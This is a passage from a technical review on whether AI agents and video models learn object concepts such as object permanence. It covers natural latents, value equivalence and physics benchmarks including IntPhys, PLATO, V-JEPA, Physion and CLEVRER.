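According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same environment tend to arrive at the same high-level summaries of it, because those summaries carry most of what one part of the world reveals about other, distant parts. If so, an agent might acquire the concept of a ball or a person without anyone building it in. The latest formal version comes from Wentworth and Lorell, who define a "natural latent" as a hidden variable $\Lambda$ that meets two conditions for a pair of observations $X_1$ and $X_2$:

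- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a gas is an example. It can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no further information about those in another.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a hidden variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is also redundant, it must be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob has. Either observation alone determines Alice's variable, so it is part of the information the two observations share, and Bob's variable must capture all of that information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee.

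The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same again. The two majorities nearly always agree. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

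Now let $X_1$ be the images before a ball rolls behind a wall and $X_2$ the images after it comes out. Both show the ball's colour and size. If the ball bounces unpredictably while out of view, you can predict little about its later movement from its earlier movement, but its colour and size stay the same. Colour and size therefore belong in a natural latent, which is some reason to expect agents to learn about objects.

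However, the natural latent also includes everything else the two sets of images share, such as the lighting and the colour of the wall, and the theorem does not separate the ball from the rest. Restricting the observations to patches around the ball would help, but choosing those patches requires already being able to pick out the ball. Bob also does not have to represent the ball's colour separately. His hidden variable could be a complete copy of $X_1$, from which Alice could calculate the colour, and the proof of the converse relies on this possibility. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to use natural latents instead, but they offer this as an intuition without proving it.

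They report no experiment of their own. They support convergence by citing babies who learn words from a handful of examples, readable features inside language models, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) on similar representations in different neural networks. Language models learn from human text, so finding human concepts in them is weak evidence of what an agent would learn from a camera and a reward.

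Nayebi proves a convergence result for agents. If two agents approach zero regret on the same bets and keep only the distinctions those bets require, their latent states are the same except for how they are labelled. This convergence comes from sharing tasks, and sharing a world would not be enough. Nayebi also cites Keller and colleagues (2025), who found a match between artificial agents and whole-brain recordings from zebrafish larvae. This is more relevant than evidence from language models, but it does not show that either the agents or the fish represent objects.

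### What an agent can leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what affects its planning. Many planning methods estimate how much future reward each state promises, then improve the estimate $v$ with the Bellman update:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

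Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards (not the margin in the betting theorem). Given a set of policies and a set of value functions, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and value function from those sets.

Suppose an agent faces a green sphere. Moving forward reaches it with probability 0.8, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Behind a wall, a cube switches sides with probability 0.3 at every step and never affects the agent or the reward. The full model has two states, one with the cube on the left ($L$) and one with it on the right ($R$). With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy of always moving forward, the update for $L$ is

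$$v_{\text{new}}(L) = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times \left[0.7\,v(L) + 0.3\,v(R)\right].$$

The update for $R$ is the same with $L$ and $R$ exchanged. If both values start at zero, they stay equal, so the bracket reduces to $v$ and both updates become $0.8 + 0.18v$. The estimates are 0.8, 0.944, 0.970, and so on, approaching 0.976. A model without a cube gives the same estimates, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting the cube. It would also lose nothing by forgetting the woman behind the wall if the reward never depended on her.

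The two models stop being equivalent once a policy or a value function depends on the cube. Suppose the agent also has a task that gives a reward of 1 if the cube is on the left at the next step. In the full model, the probability of this reward is 0.7 from $L$ and 0.3 from $R$, whereas a model without the cube has the same probability for both. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions never enlarges the set of acceptable models, and that the true model always stays in it. With 100 states and nine actions, the transition probabilities contain 89,100 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for nine suitably independent policies and 50 independent value functions leaves at most 45,000 of them free, and requiring them for 100 functions leaves none. If the agent has to evaluate a sufficiently varied set of policies and functions, value equivalence therefore leads to the same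 full model as the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

In practice, agents rarely face that much variety, and their capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues tested small models on tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when capacity was low. They suggest that the game-playing system MuZero works on a similar principle.

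Value equivalence allows an agent to leave the cube out of its model but does not require it to. Dreamer-v3 also learns to compress its observations, so its training encourages it to keep track of a cube that sometimes comes into view. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

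### Concepts unlike ours

An agent that has to keep track of hidden things may still divide them up in an unfamiliar way. Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect this. Reality can be divided up in many ways, and human concepts partly reflect human needs and brains. Other concepts may work better, just as advanced mathematics makes some hard problems easy. The world may also be very different from the everyday picture of it, in which case a more accurate system would move further from human concepts. Inventing new concepts takes computing power, but Del Rivo thinks this will matter less as systems become more capable.

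Del Rivo expects concepts to diverge most when they are theoretical, such as those of physics, or invented for a purpose, such as "pawn", which would occur only to someone inventing or playing a game. Del Rivo expects the least divergence in everyday perceptual concepts such as "table", "dog" and "person". The concept of a dog has changed far less since ancient Greece than physics has, and there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use.

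The claim covers only a system that can already pick out dogs reliably, so it offers limited reassurance. Del Rivo explicitly does not claim that every architecture will learn to pick them out. An agent rewarded for touching green spheres may be more like the chess player, whose concepts depend on the game, and may keep track only of which moves turn the image green.

### Which training conditions should favour object concepts

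If agents learn only what affects their reward, hiding an object is not enough to make them represent it. The object also has to affect reward, and the best action for the same view of a wall has to depend on what went behind it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, occlusion could be enough even for an object that never affects reward, provided that objects reappear with the same colour and size and that the agent has to predict images with limited capacity. Researchers could use the cube to compare these views by training one agent to predict images and another to predict only rewards and values, letting the cube come into view now and then, and probing both latent states for it while it is hidden.

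On either view, memory demands should encourage an agent to represent objects, but a long delay before a single choice requires it to remember only that choice. Tight memory limits could encourage or discourage object representations, because they would push an agent to discard objects that do not affect its reward, but also to store the few properties that persist instead of whole images.

Varied goals have the most support, since the world-model theorems and value equivalence both imply that such goals force the agent to make more distinctions. If an agent must sometimes fetch a hidden ball, sometimes avoid it and sometimes knock it into something else, a single record of the ball's position and motion would serve all three goals. None of the theorems proves that the agent will store the information in that form, though limited capacity makes it more likely. The goals should take several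 steps and depend on the state of the simulated world, not on the camera image. Moving one object at a time between episodes would also push the agent to learn what affects what.

If the agent is meant to look after people, its training should also include accidents far more often than they happen in life. Otherwise, it could do well on nearly every goal even if its model predicted that shelves never fall.

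## Surprise at impossible events: IntPhys, PLATO and video models

Researchers have adapted the infant looking-time method for machines by measuring prediction error instead of looking time. A model in which shelves never fall, for example, will predict badly when one does. Almost all the systems tested this way only watch video, so the results show what a system can learn about objects by predicting, and are only indirect evidence about agents.

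### From looking time to a surprise score

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, compute a surprise score by giving a video model a few frames and having it predict the next few. Their model predicts a description of those frames, in the form of a long list of numbers, and not the images themselves. Write $\hat z_t$ for the description it predicts at time $t$, and $z_t$ for the description it computes from the real frames. The surprise is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists:

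$$S_t = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_1.$$

The score for a whole video is the average of $S_t$, or sometimes its maximum.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, which then drops. For simplicity, the description has only two numbers, the first of which is high when a ball is in view. The model predicts (0.9, 0.2). In the possible video, the ball is there and the real description is (0.8, 0.3), so the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. In the impossible video, the floor is empty and the real description is (0.1, 0.3), so the surprise is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the surprise was 0.3 at each of three earlier moments, when the videos were identical, the averages are 0.275 for the possible video and 0.45 for the impossible one. The impossible video has the higher average, so the model gets this pair right. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs a model gets right, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

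Real differences are much smaller. In one set of object permanence videos, Garrido and colleagues found an average surprise of about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones. Within matched pairs, the impossible video scored only 0.008 higher on average, but it nearly always scored higher. The scores of the possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.016, twice that difference, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. A single video's score is therefore a poor guide to whether the event was possible.

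### IntPhys and its sets of four

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, used a game engine to make short videos in which objects move while screens rise and fall. Their benchmark, IntPhys, tests object permanence, continuity and shape constancy (objects keep their shapes).

A system can train on 15,000 videos, all showing possible events. The test contains another 3,600 videos for each principle, which vary in the number of objects, how the objects move, and whether the violation happens in plain view or behind a screen.

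The test videos come in sets of four. In a simple set, a screen hides one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos and changes in the two impossible ones, where one object becomes two or two become one. Riochet and colleagues assemble all four videos from the same frames, so the impossible pair contains the same images as the possible pair, in a different combination.

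This protects the test against a model that has no memory but predicts two objects less accurately than one. Suppose such a model gives a surprise score of 0.50 to any video that ends with one object and 0.55 to any that ends with two. The score is higher when one object becomes two than when one stays one, which could be mistaken for detecting the violation. But the score is lower when two become one than when two stay two. The possible and impossible videos both total 1.05, so the totals don't distinguish them. If the model also remembered the starting number, and each violation added 0.03, the totals would be 1.05 for the possible videos and 1.11 for the impossible ones. IntPhys counts a set as correct if the impossible videos are rated less plausible in total. A second, harder measure compares videos across all the sets, so an impossible event in an easy scene has to be rated less plausible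 than a possible event in a difficult one.

Riochet and colleagues tested two neural networks as baselines. The networks failed to produce convincing motion when predicting raw pixels, so the researchers had them predict a simplified picture that marked each point as background, screen or object. On object permanence, the better network got 7 per cent of the sets wrong when the violation happened in plain view, but 52 per cent, no better than guessing, when it happened behind a screen. Each prediction started from only two frames, so the networks had little chance of keeping track of what a screen had hidden.

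The researchers also had 540 people rate the plausibility of single videos. Their error rates were 18 per cent for visible violations of object permanence, 30 per cent for hidden ones, and 47 per cent for hidden violations of continuity. In some videos an object disappeared behind a screen and later came back, and people may have missed this because they compared only the beginning with the end. Adults have object permanence, so their mistakes reflect limited attention, and a model that makes fewer mistakes than people on IntPhys does not necessarily have a better concept of an object.

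### Giving a system objects: ADEPT and PLATO

Early attempts to do better built object representations into the system. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presented ADEPT, which works in four steps.

1. A neural network divides the image into objects and estimates the position, velocity and rough shape of each. It treats large screens as thin slabs and everything else as ellipsoids.
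2. ADEPT keeps many guesses about the whole scene, including objects it can no longer see, and a physics engine moves each guess forward in time.
3. It compares the guesses with the next image and gives more weight to those that fit.
4. Its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the weighted guesses gave to what it observed.

If ADEPT's guesses give a probability of 0.9 to a ball being behind a screen, finding it there produces a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Finding an empty floor that they gave a probability of 0.01 produces a surprise of 4.6. The physics engine lets objects appear, vanish or change speed for no reason, with a very low probability, because otherwise a vanished ball would contradict every guess and ADEPT could not continue.

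Smith and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 videos that contained no collisions, then tested ADEPT on eight scenarios from infant research, including the drawbridge-like screen that Baillargeon and colleagues had used in 1985. ADEPT gave the impossible video the higher score in 79 per cent of comparisons, against 63 per cent for the best of three networks without built-in objects. Only ADEPT beat chance in all eight scenarios, and its accuracy was close to that of human adults in six. Among the cases it handled less well were videos in which a ball that should have stopped at a wall turned up on the far side. ADEPT sometimes kept representing the ball on the near side and treated the difference as a small error in locating it, because its comparison measured distance and ignored the wall in between.

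ADEPT's designers supplied both the objects and the physics. Its results are good evidence that a system that represents hidden objects will react to violations roughly as people do, but they provide no evidence that a system can learn to represent those objects.

PLATO, which Piloto and colleagues introduced in 2022, has to learn the physics. It receives each video frame and a mask that outlines every object, and compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers. It keeps a separate slot for each of up to eight objects, along with a record of their past codes. A second network works out how the objects affect one another and predicts each object's code in the next frame. The surprise score is the error in the picture that PLATO reconstructs from these predictions.

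The training videos showed objects rolling, colliding, stacking and falling into containers, but never the events in the test. The test had 5,000 sets of four videos for each of five concepts. These were solidity, continuity, object persistence (close to object permanence), "unchangeableness" (objects keep properties such as their shape) and "directional inertia" (a moving object changes direction only as the laws of motion allow). The designers spliced the videos so that every pair of neighbouring frames in an impossible video also appeared in a possible one, which meant that no momentary jump could reveal the violation.

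For comparison, the designers built a "flat" version that represented the whole scene with a single code of 128 numbers, the same total as in PLATO's eight slots. It had about four million more parameters than PLATO.

| Concept | PLATO accuracy | Flat version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | 66% | 49% |

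The flat version's results on continuity and inertia also varied widely between training runs. PLATO trained on 300,000 short videos, but 50,000 of them, about 28 hours, were enough for an average accuracy of 75 per cent. Without retraining, it also passed the drawbridge test from the ADEPT videos, with 97 per cent accuracy on the longer version.

So at this scale, separate object slots made a large difference. But PLATO did not have to discover the objects, because it was given masks that showed where each one was and which object in one frame was the same as which object in the next. Riochet and colleagues regard linking an object to its earlier self as part of the object permanence problem, so in IntPhys they shuffle the mask labels at every frame to remove that link. The masks alone did not produce PLATO's effect, since it showed none before its prediction network was trained. Its success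 therefore shows that a system can learn how objects behave once something else has identified and tracked them.

### V-JEPA and natural video

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a system that has no object slots and is never given object masks or told what an object is. It trains on ordinary videos of people cooking, playing sports and handling things. The researchers hide large blocks of each video, and V-JEPA predicts a description of the missing parts from what remains. One network produces the descriptions while another learns to predict them, so the descriptions can leave out unpredictable details.

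The largest version reached 98 per cent pairwise accuracy on IntPhys without training on its videos. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, another set of simulated videos, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. To test each property separately, the researchers used a somewhat smaller version, which they trained five times on tutorial videos. They compared it with 20 untrained networks, because a flaw in a benchmark can allow even an untrained network to score above 50 per cent. The table shows the untrained networks' accuracy in brackets, and a dash means that the benchmark does not test the property.

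| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 86% (51%) | 71% (54%) | 72% (53%) |
| Continuity | 86% (51%) | 65% (55%) | – |
| Shape constancy | 84% (52%) | – | – |
| Support | – | 98% (58%) | – |
| Gravity | – | 75% (55%) | no reliable gain |
| Inertia | – | 62% (54%) | – |
| Solidity | – | no reliable gain | no reliable gain |
| Collision | – | no reliable gain | – |
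| Colour constancy | – | no reliable gain | – |

V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape, and worst on tests of how objects affect one another. It failed the gravity and solidity tests in InfLevel-lab because it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Those tests require a system to remember an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom.

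On the private test set of IntPhys, the largest V-JEPA made almost no errors when comparing pairs of videos, even when the violation happened behind a screen. On single videos, its error rate for object permanence was 8 per cent for visible violations and 28 per cent for hidden ones, against 18 and 30 per cent for people. For hidden breaks in continuity, the error rate was 44 per cent for V-JEPA and 47 per cent for people. The results on pairs imply that V-JEPA's predictions must depend on what was in view before the screen hid it. A preference for certain endings cannot explain these results, because IntPhys uses each ending in both possible and impossible videos.

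Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA does well because it predicts in a learned representation space. VideoMAEv2, which trains in a similar way but predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with the language models is weaker, because the researchers asked them in words which video was impossible instead of measuring their prediction errors. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) classes Cosmos, a video generator, with the pixel predictors because it predicts in a compressed space made for reproducing images. Cosmos still reached 85 per cent on the original IntPhys, so V-JEPA's kind of prediction may help but is not the only kind that works.

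Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without any of the built-in expectations about objects that core knowledge theories propose. In one experiment, 128 hours of tutorial videos were enough for more than 70 per cent accuracy on every property in IntPhys. V-JEPA went over those videos repeatedly, though, until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, which is more than an infant has seen. The choice of videos also mattered. A version trained only on short clips of people moving objects scored close to chance.

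Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a small V-JEPA on about 868 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of infants and young children. After training, it scored near 50 per cent on PLATO's test videos and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. Its training covered only about 1,500 hours, counting repeats, so more might have helped. Xu and Cai also tested three V-JEPA models trained by other researchers, two of them large. All four models scored below 50 per cent on directional inertia, where PLATO had reached 73 per cent. PLATO had been trained on the same kind of scene and given the object masks, so its higher score does not prove that slots are necessary. But the results do show that V-JEPA's success on IntPhys does not carry over to every test of the same type.

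For GRASP and InfLevel-lab, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave V-JEPA the best score on each property. The reported accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and it fell somewhat when they fixed the number. V-JEPA often did better when it was given fewer frames and predicted further ahead. With only two frames, the context can show a ball just before a screen hides it, and the model can predict what will be there when the screen drops. It doesn't have to keep track of the ball in between, as an agent that acts moment by moment would.

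### IntPhys 2

Because V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, Bordes and colleagues built a harder successor, IntPhys 2, from 1,416 realistic videos. It tests permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. In every scene, something goes out of view, either behind an object or because the camera turns away and back, usually for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The videos again come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks. The ball either rolls straight on, which is possible only if the path is clear, or changes course, which is possible only if there are bricks.

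People judged the videos far more accurately than the models of 2025 did. Three people rated each video, and the majority judgement was right for 96.4 per cent of the main set. It was right for 92.4 per cent of a held-out set, which has moving cameras and realistic objects and for which the researchers keep the answers secret.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
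|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The main-set scores are each model's best from about a dozen runs with different settings. The video predictors also had an advantage over people because they only had to rank two matched videos, while people judged each video alone. V-JEPA 2 reached 75 per cent on continuity with a moving camera, but Bordes and colleagues warn that scores on such small subsets are unreliable. They suggest that the greater demand on short-term memory partly explains the drop from IntPhys. The scenes are also more complex, and the scores do not show which difficulty mattered more.

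*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) came close to the human score without any training on video. It applied four networks that describe still images to each video, one frame at a time. The descriptions trace a path through a space of many dimensions, and the method picks the video whose path is more irregular, for example with sharper turns or larger changes in speed. Each network alone was right on 59 to 62 per cent of the IntPhys 2 pairs, more than V-JEPA 2. A majority vote reached 77.5 per cent, and using whichever network separated the two videos most strongly reached 93.3 per cent.

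This result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about object permanence. The networks process every frame separately, so they cannot represent an object while it is out of view. A video played backwards would give the same path in reverse. Internò and colleagues also compared one of their measures with recordings of human brain activity. While objects were hidden, the human signal stayed high, which is consistent with people keeping track of them, but the measure fell towards zero. The researchers call the link between these paths and physics purely statistical and do not claim that the networks represent physics.

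Instead of using a model's prediction error, some researchers train a probe to classify videos as possible or impossible from the model's internal activity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that such probes judged single IntPhys 2 videos correctly about 55 to 68 per cent of the time, with little difference between video generators and models like V-JEPA 2. These models contain some information about physical possibility, but a simple probe recovers little of it.

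### What else can raise the score

Like looking time, prediction error can rise for reasons other than impossibility. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 with a sphere that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the opening.

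V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether there was an opening or a platform underneath. If the error measured physical surprise, it would have been higher for the impossible continuation in both settings. Because it followed the sphere's movement instead, the model seemed to understand support when there was an opening and to get it backwards when there was a platform. In a test with only the opening, it would have appeared to understand physics. The researchers also looked for a fixed error threshold above which a video would count as impossible, but the one they chose wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos.

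They then made still videos by repeating a single frame from videos of simulated objects. Nothing impossible happens in the still videos, yet on average they had a higher error than the originals. One likely reason is that V-JEPA 2 was trained on natural video, where a frozen scene is rare. In another experiment, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, although the physical events stayed the same.

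V-JEPA's near-perfect score on IntPhys still stands, since the sets of four rule out a constant preference for one kind of movement. But these results show that the same kind of score can fail completely in another simple scene. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that even on IntPhys, a model's accuracy does not correspond to whether its predictor represents a hidden object as still present.

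A model may also get a pair right because of something elsewhere in the image. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation becomes visible, then compared the errors there with the errors over the whole image. In one of PLATO's test pairs, the impossible video's error was higher by 0.0691 at the violation but lower by 0.0169 when averaged over the whole image, so the usual method counted the pair as wrong. In another pair, the impossible video's error was lower by 0.0318 at the violation but higher by 0.0007 over the whole image, so the usual method counted the pair as correct because of errors in the background.

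The two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs for an early version of the model they had trained on children's videos. That version got fewer than half of the pairs right by either method, so the figure may not apply to better models. But a model that other researchers had trained on infants' videos scored about 80 per cent on continuity by the usual method, and only 54 per cent when surprise was measured at the place of the violation. Measuring surprise there is therefore a useful check on a high score, although one of the large V-JEPA models improved, from about 68 to 73 per cent.

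### Watching and acting

A system can predict well without using its predictions for anything. Riochet and colleagues describe IntPhys as a diagnostic tool that does not measure how well a system can use what it has learned. For example, a video model may produce a large prediction error when a screen drops to reveal an empty floor where an object should be, yet have no mechanism for making an agent look behind the screen.

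The score rises only when the violation becomes visible, which would be too late for a robot that has to help an injured woman behind a wall. A high score also does not show that a model treats a ball as a separate thing, since V-JEPA's description covers the whole scene. The principles in IntPhys and IntPhys 2 concern how objects persist and move, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model distinguishes a person from any other solid object.

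Garrido and colleagues note that V-JEPA predicts only as an observer, and suggest that a system may need to handle objects to learn how they interact. A few researchers have begun to apply the surprise test to models that take actions into account. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a world model that predicts outcomes in simulated control tasks. In three environments, its surprise score rose when the researchers moved an object instantly to a random place. Hristov and colleagues found that the model's error grew when they supplied the wrong actions, which confirmed that it uses the actions it receives. But its error also grew when they changed only the colours. An object that jumps to a new place changes the image at once, so a model can register the jump without keeping track of anything out of sight.

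## Predicting what happens next: Physion and tests of causal understanding

Unlike tests of surprise, prediction tests stop a video early, and the system must predict what will happen next. This is closer to what an agent needs, because planning means comparing possible futures. But a system can predict correctly without representing lasting objects, or predict their motion badly even though it represents them.

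### Will the red object touch the yellow one?

For *Physion*, Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) made short videos in a physics simulator and asked whether the red object in each would touch the yellow one by the time everything came to rest. The eight scenarios show dominoes falling, stacks standing or toppling, objects colliding, containers holding things, objects dropping and bouncing, rings hanging on posts, things rolling or sliding, and cloth draping over objects. Contact indicates a different physical outcome in each scenario, such as whether the tower fell or the bowl caught the ball.

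The researchers recruited 800 people, 100 for each scenario, and excluded 112 who scored too low on attention checks. Each person practised on ten clips with feedback, then watched the first 1.5 seconds of 150 clips and predicted whether each would end in contact, as half of them did.

A vision model has no built-in way to answer yes or no, so Bear and colleagues added one.

1. The model, or a prediction network attached to it, trains on 2,000 videos per scenario, with no information about which ones end in contact.
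2. The researchers freeze the model, so that nothing inside it changes any more.
3. They show it the first 1.5 seconds of 1,000 new clips per scenario and record its internal activity as a list of numbers $z$, which covers both the frames it saw and the frames it predicted.
4. Using the known outcomes of these clips, they fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ in the formula $P(\text{contact}) = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)})$.
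5. They apply the formula to the clips that people judged.

The table gives the share of correct answers in four of the scenarios, with the average over all eight.

| System | What it works from | Average | Support | Link | Roll | Drape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 75% | 76% | 64% | 88% | 68% |
| DPI | True particle positions | 71% | 63% | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| GNS | True particle positions | 70% | 70% | 73% | 74% | 65% |
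| DeiT | Video; first trained on labelled photographs | 64% | 69% | 59% | 62% | 61% |
| RPIN | Video; trained on marked object positions | 61% | 62% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| CSWM | Video; slots without labels | 58% | 69% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| SVG | Video; no slots | 56% | 60% | 54% | 56% | 55% |
| OP3 | Video; slots without labels | 52% | 52% | 55% | 54% | 55% |

Bear and colleagues report an overall human figure of 71 per cent, which is lower than the average of their scenario figures and the same as DPI's.

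Physion concludes that models with object-centric representations generally do better than those without, but the evidence is mixed. CSWM beat SVG, but OP3, which has similar slots, did worse than SVG in these figures. In both CSWM and OP3, each slot could hold one object, but nothing forces it to. DeiT has no slots and beat every object-centric model that worked from video. Its earlier training on photographs gave it an advantage, so the comparison shows only that good visual features helped more than slots, not that slots are useless.

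### Is the problem seeing or predicting?

DPI and GNS are graph networks that represent a scene as thousands of particles, with links between neighbouring particles that transmit the effects of a push. The simulator gives them every particle's true position, so they never process an image. A vision model has to work out what is where and then predict how it will move, while a graph network only has to predict the movement. Since the graph networks came close to people and the vision models did not, Bear and colleagues identify perception as the main bottleneck.

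The graph networks had other advantages that complicate this comparison. They also learned from the true future positions of the particles, which are a much better training signal for physics than video. And they received the shapes of hidden surfaces, which no camera could have captured.

Two further results suggest that the vision models were bad at predicting as well as at seeing. When the researchers gave them the whole video, so that they had to detect contact rather than forecast it, their accuracy rose by about nine percentage points. Their features therefore contained some information about where objects were in relation to one another. When the researchers fitted the formula without the predicted frames, the vision models did just as well on average, so their predictions had added nothing useful. Whatever lifted them above chance was already present in the first 1.5 seconds, perhaps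 something as simple as the lean of a stack. A system can learn that leaning stacks tend to fall without representing any block as the same block over time.

Varied training helped with unfamiliar scenes. Models trained on seven scenarios did only slightly worse on the eighth than models trained on all eight, but models trained on one scenario usually did badly on the others.

### Properties that only show in motion

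In Physion, an object's shape and position largely determine what it will do. *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) made the outcome depend on mass, friction, elasticity and deformability, which a single image does not reveal. In one scenario, a brown domino falls towards a blue one, which topples and lands on a target if it is light but may stay upright if it is heavy.

The video first shows the objects in a collision, which lets a viewer work out how heavy they are. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects are moved to new positions, because some, such as fallen dominoes, have to be reset before they can be used again. When the curtain opens, the objects move briefly before the video stops, and the viewer has to predict whether the red object will hit the yellow one. The videos come in pairs that look identical at the start of this second part but end differently. A system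 that relied only on the first frame of that part would give the same answer for both videos and be right exactly half the time.

Tung and colleagues tested each model with and without the earlier part of the video. The best vision model, SlotFormer, keeps a separate slot for each object. It was right 56.7 per cent of the time with the earlier part and 56.2 per cent without it, so it made almost no use of what the earlier collision revealed. DPI-Net, the same kind of graph network as Physion's DPI, improved from 60 to 76 per cent on mass but gained nothing on friction or elasticity. The researchers suggest it may have learned to infer mass, but they also list the hidden properties among its inputs, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from inference.

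People were right only about 60 per cent of the time, which makes the models look more similar to them than they are. Every model did worse than people on the videos that people found easy, and better on those that people usually got wrong. SlotFormer's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.12, whereas the answers of two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.37.

The test has remained hard. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 384 of the test's videos, all with rigid objects. GPT-5.5 was right on 58.1 per cent of them, Gemini 3 Flash on 51.6 per cent, and the researchers' own system, PhysMind, on 59.6 per cent. PhysMind uses a language model to direct specialised tools that outline and track each object, reconstruct it in three dimensions, and estimate speeds, friction, bounciness and relative masses from the observed motion. It then simulates what happens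 next in the reconstructed scene. With 384 videos, chance alone can shift a score by about five points either way, so PhysMind's lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to show that PhysMind is better.

A viewer doesn't need object permanence to do well on Physion++, even though the domino must keep its weight while the curtain hides it. The objects change places behind the curtain, so a viewer can't follow a particular domino and can only match it by its appearance. The rule "in this video, dark blue things are heavy" would work as well as a representation of one lasting domino.

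### What would have happened without the grey cube

A system can predict well without learning what causes what, so *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) pairs about 305,000 questions of four types with 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a table.

- **Descriptive:** what is in the video, for example how many metal objects are moving when it ends.
- **Explanatory:** which objects or earlier events were responsible for a collision.
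- **Predictive:** which of two events will happen after the video ends. The simulation runs for two more seconds, which viewers never see.
- **Counterfactual:** which events would happen if, say, one object were not there.

Suppose a red sphere rolls at 10 centimetres per second towards a blue cylinder 40 centimetres away. After two seconds, a grey cube slides in and knocks the sphere sideways into a green cube. Elsewhere on the table, a yellow sphere hits a purple cube. Which collisions would happen without the grey cube? A system could work out the answer as follows, ignoring friction and the objects' sizes.

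1. It goes back to the moment before the grey cube touched anything, when the red sphere had travelled 20 centimetres.
2. It removes the grey cube but keeps every other object, with the speed and direction it had at that moment.
3. It runs the scene forward again. The red sphere covers the remaining 20 centimetres and hits the blue cylinder after four seconds in all. It never reaches the green cube.
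4. The yellow sphere still hits the purple cube, because the grey cube had no effect on either.

To get this answer, the system has to change one thing, hold the others fixed and recalculate. Continuing the video from its last frame would not work, because the sphere hits the blue cylinder only in a course of events that never took place. Deleting the collisions that involved the grey cube and keeping the rest would also fail, because the red sphere would still hit the green cube. To change only the grey cube, the system needs some way of separating it from the rest of the scene, though this could be an edit to the image rather than a slot in its model.

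Explanatory questions are less demanding because Yi and colleagues count an object's collision as a cause of its next collision. If a sphere brushes against a cube and then hits a cylinder that it would have hit anyway, the brush still counts as a cause of the second collision. A system could therefore answer such questions by tracing chains of contact.

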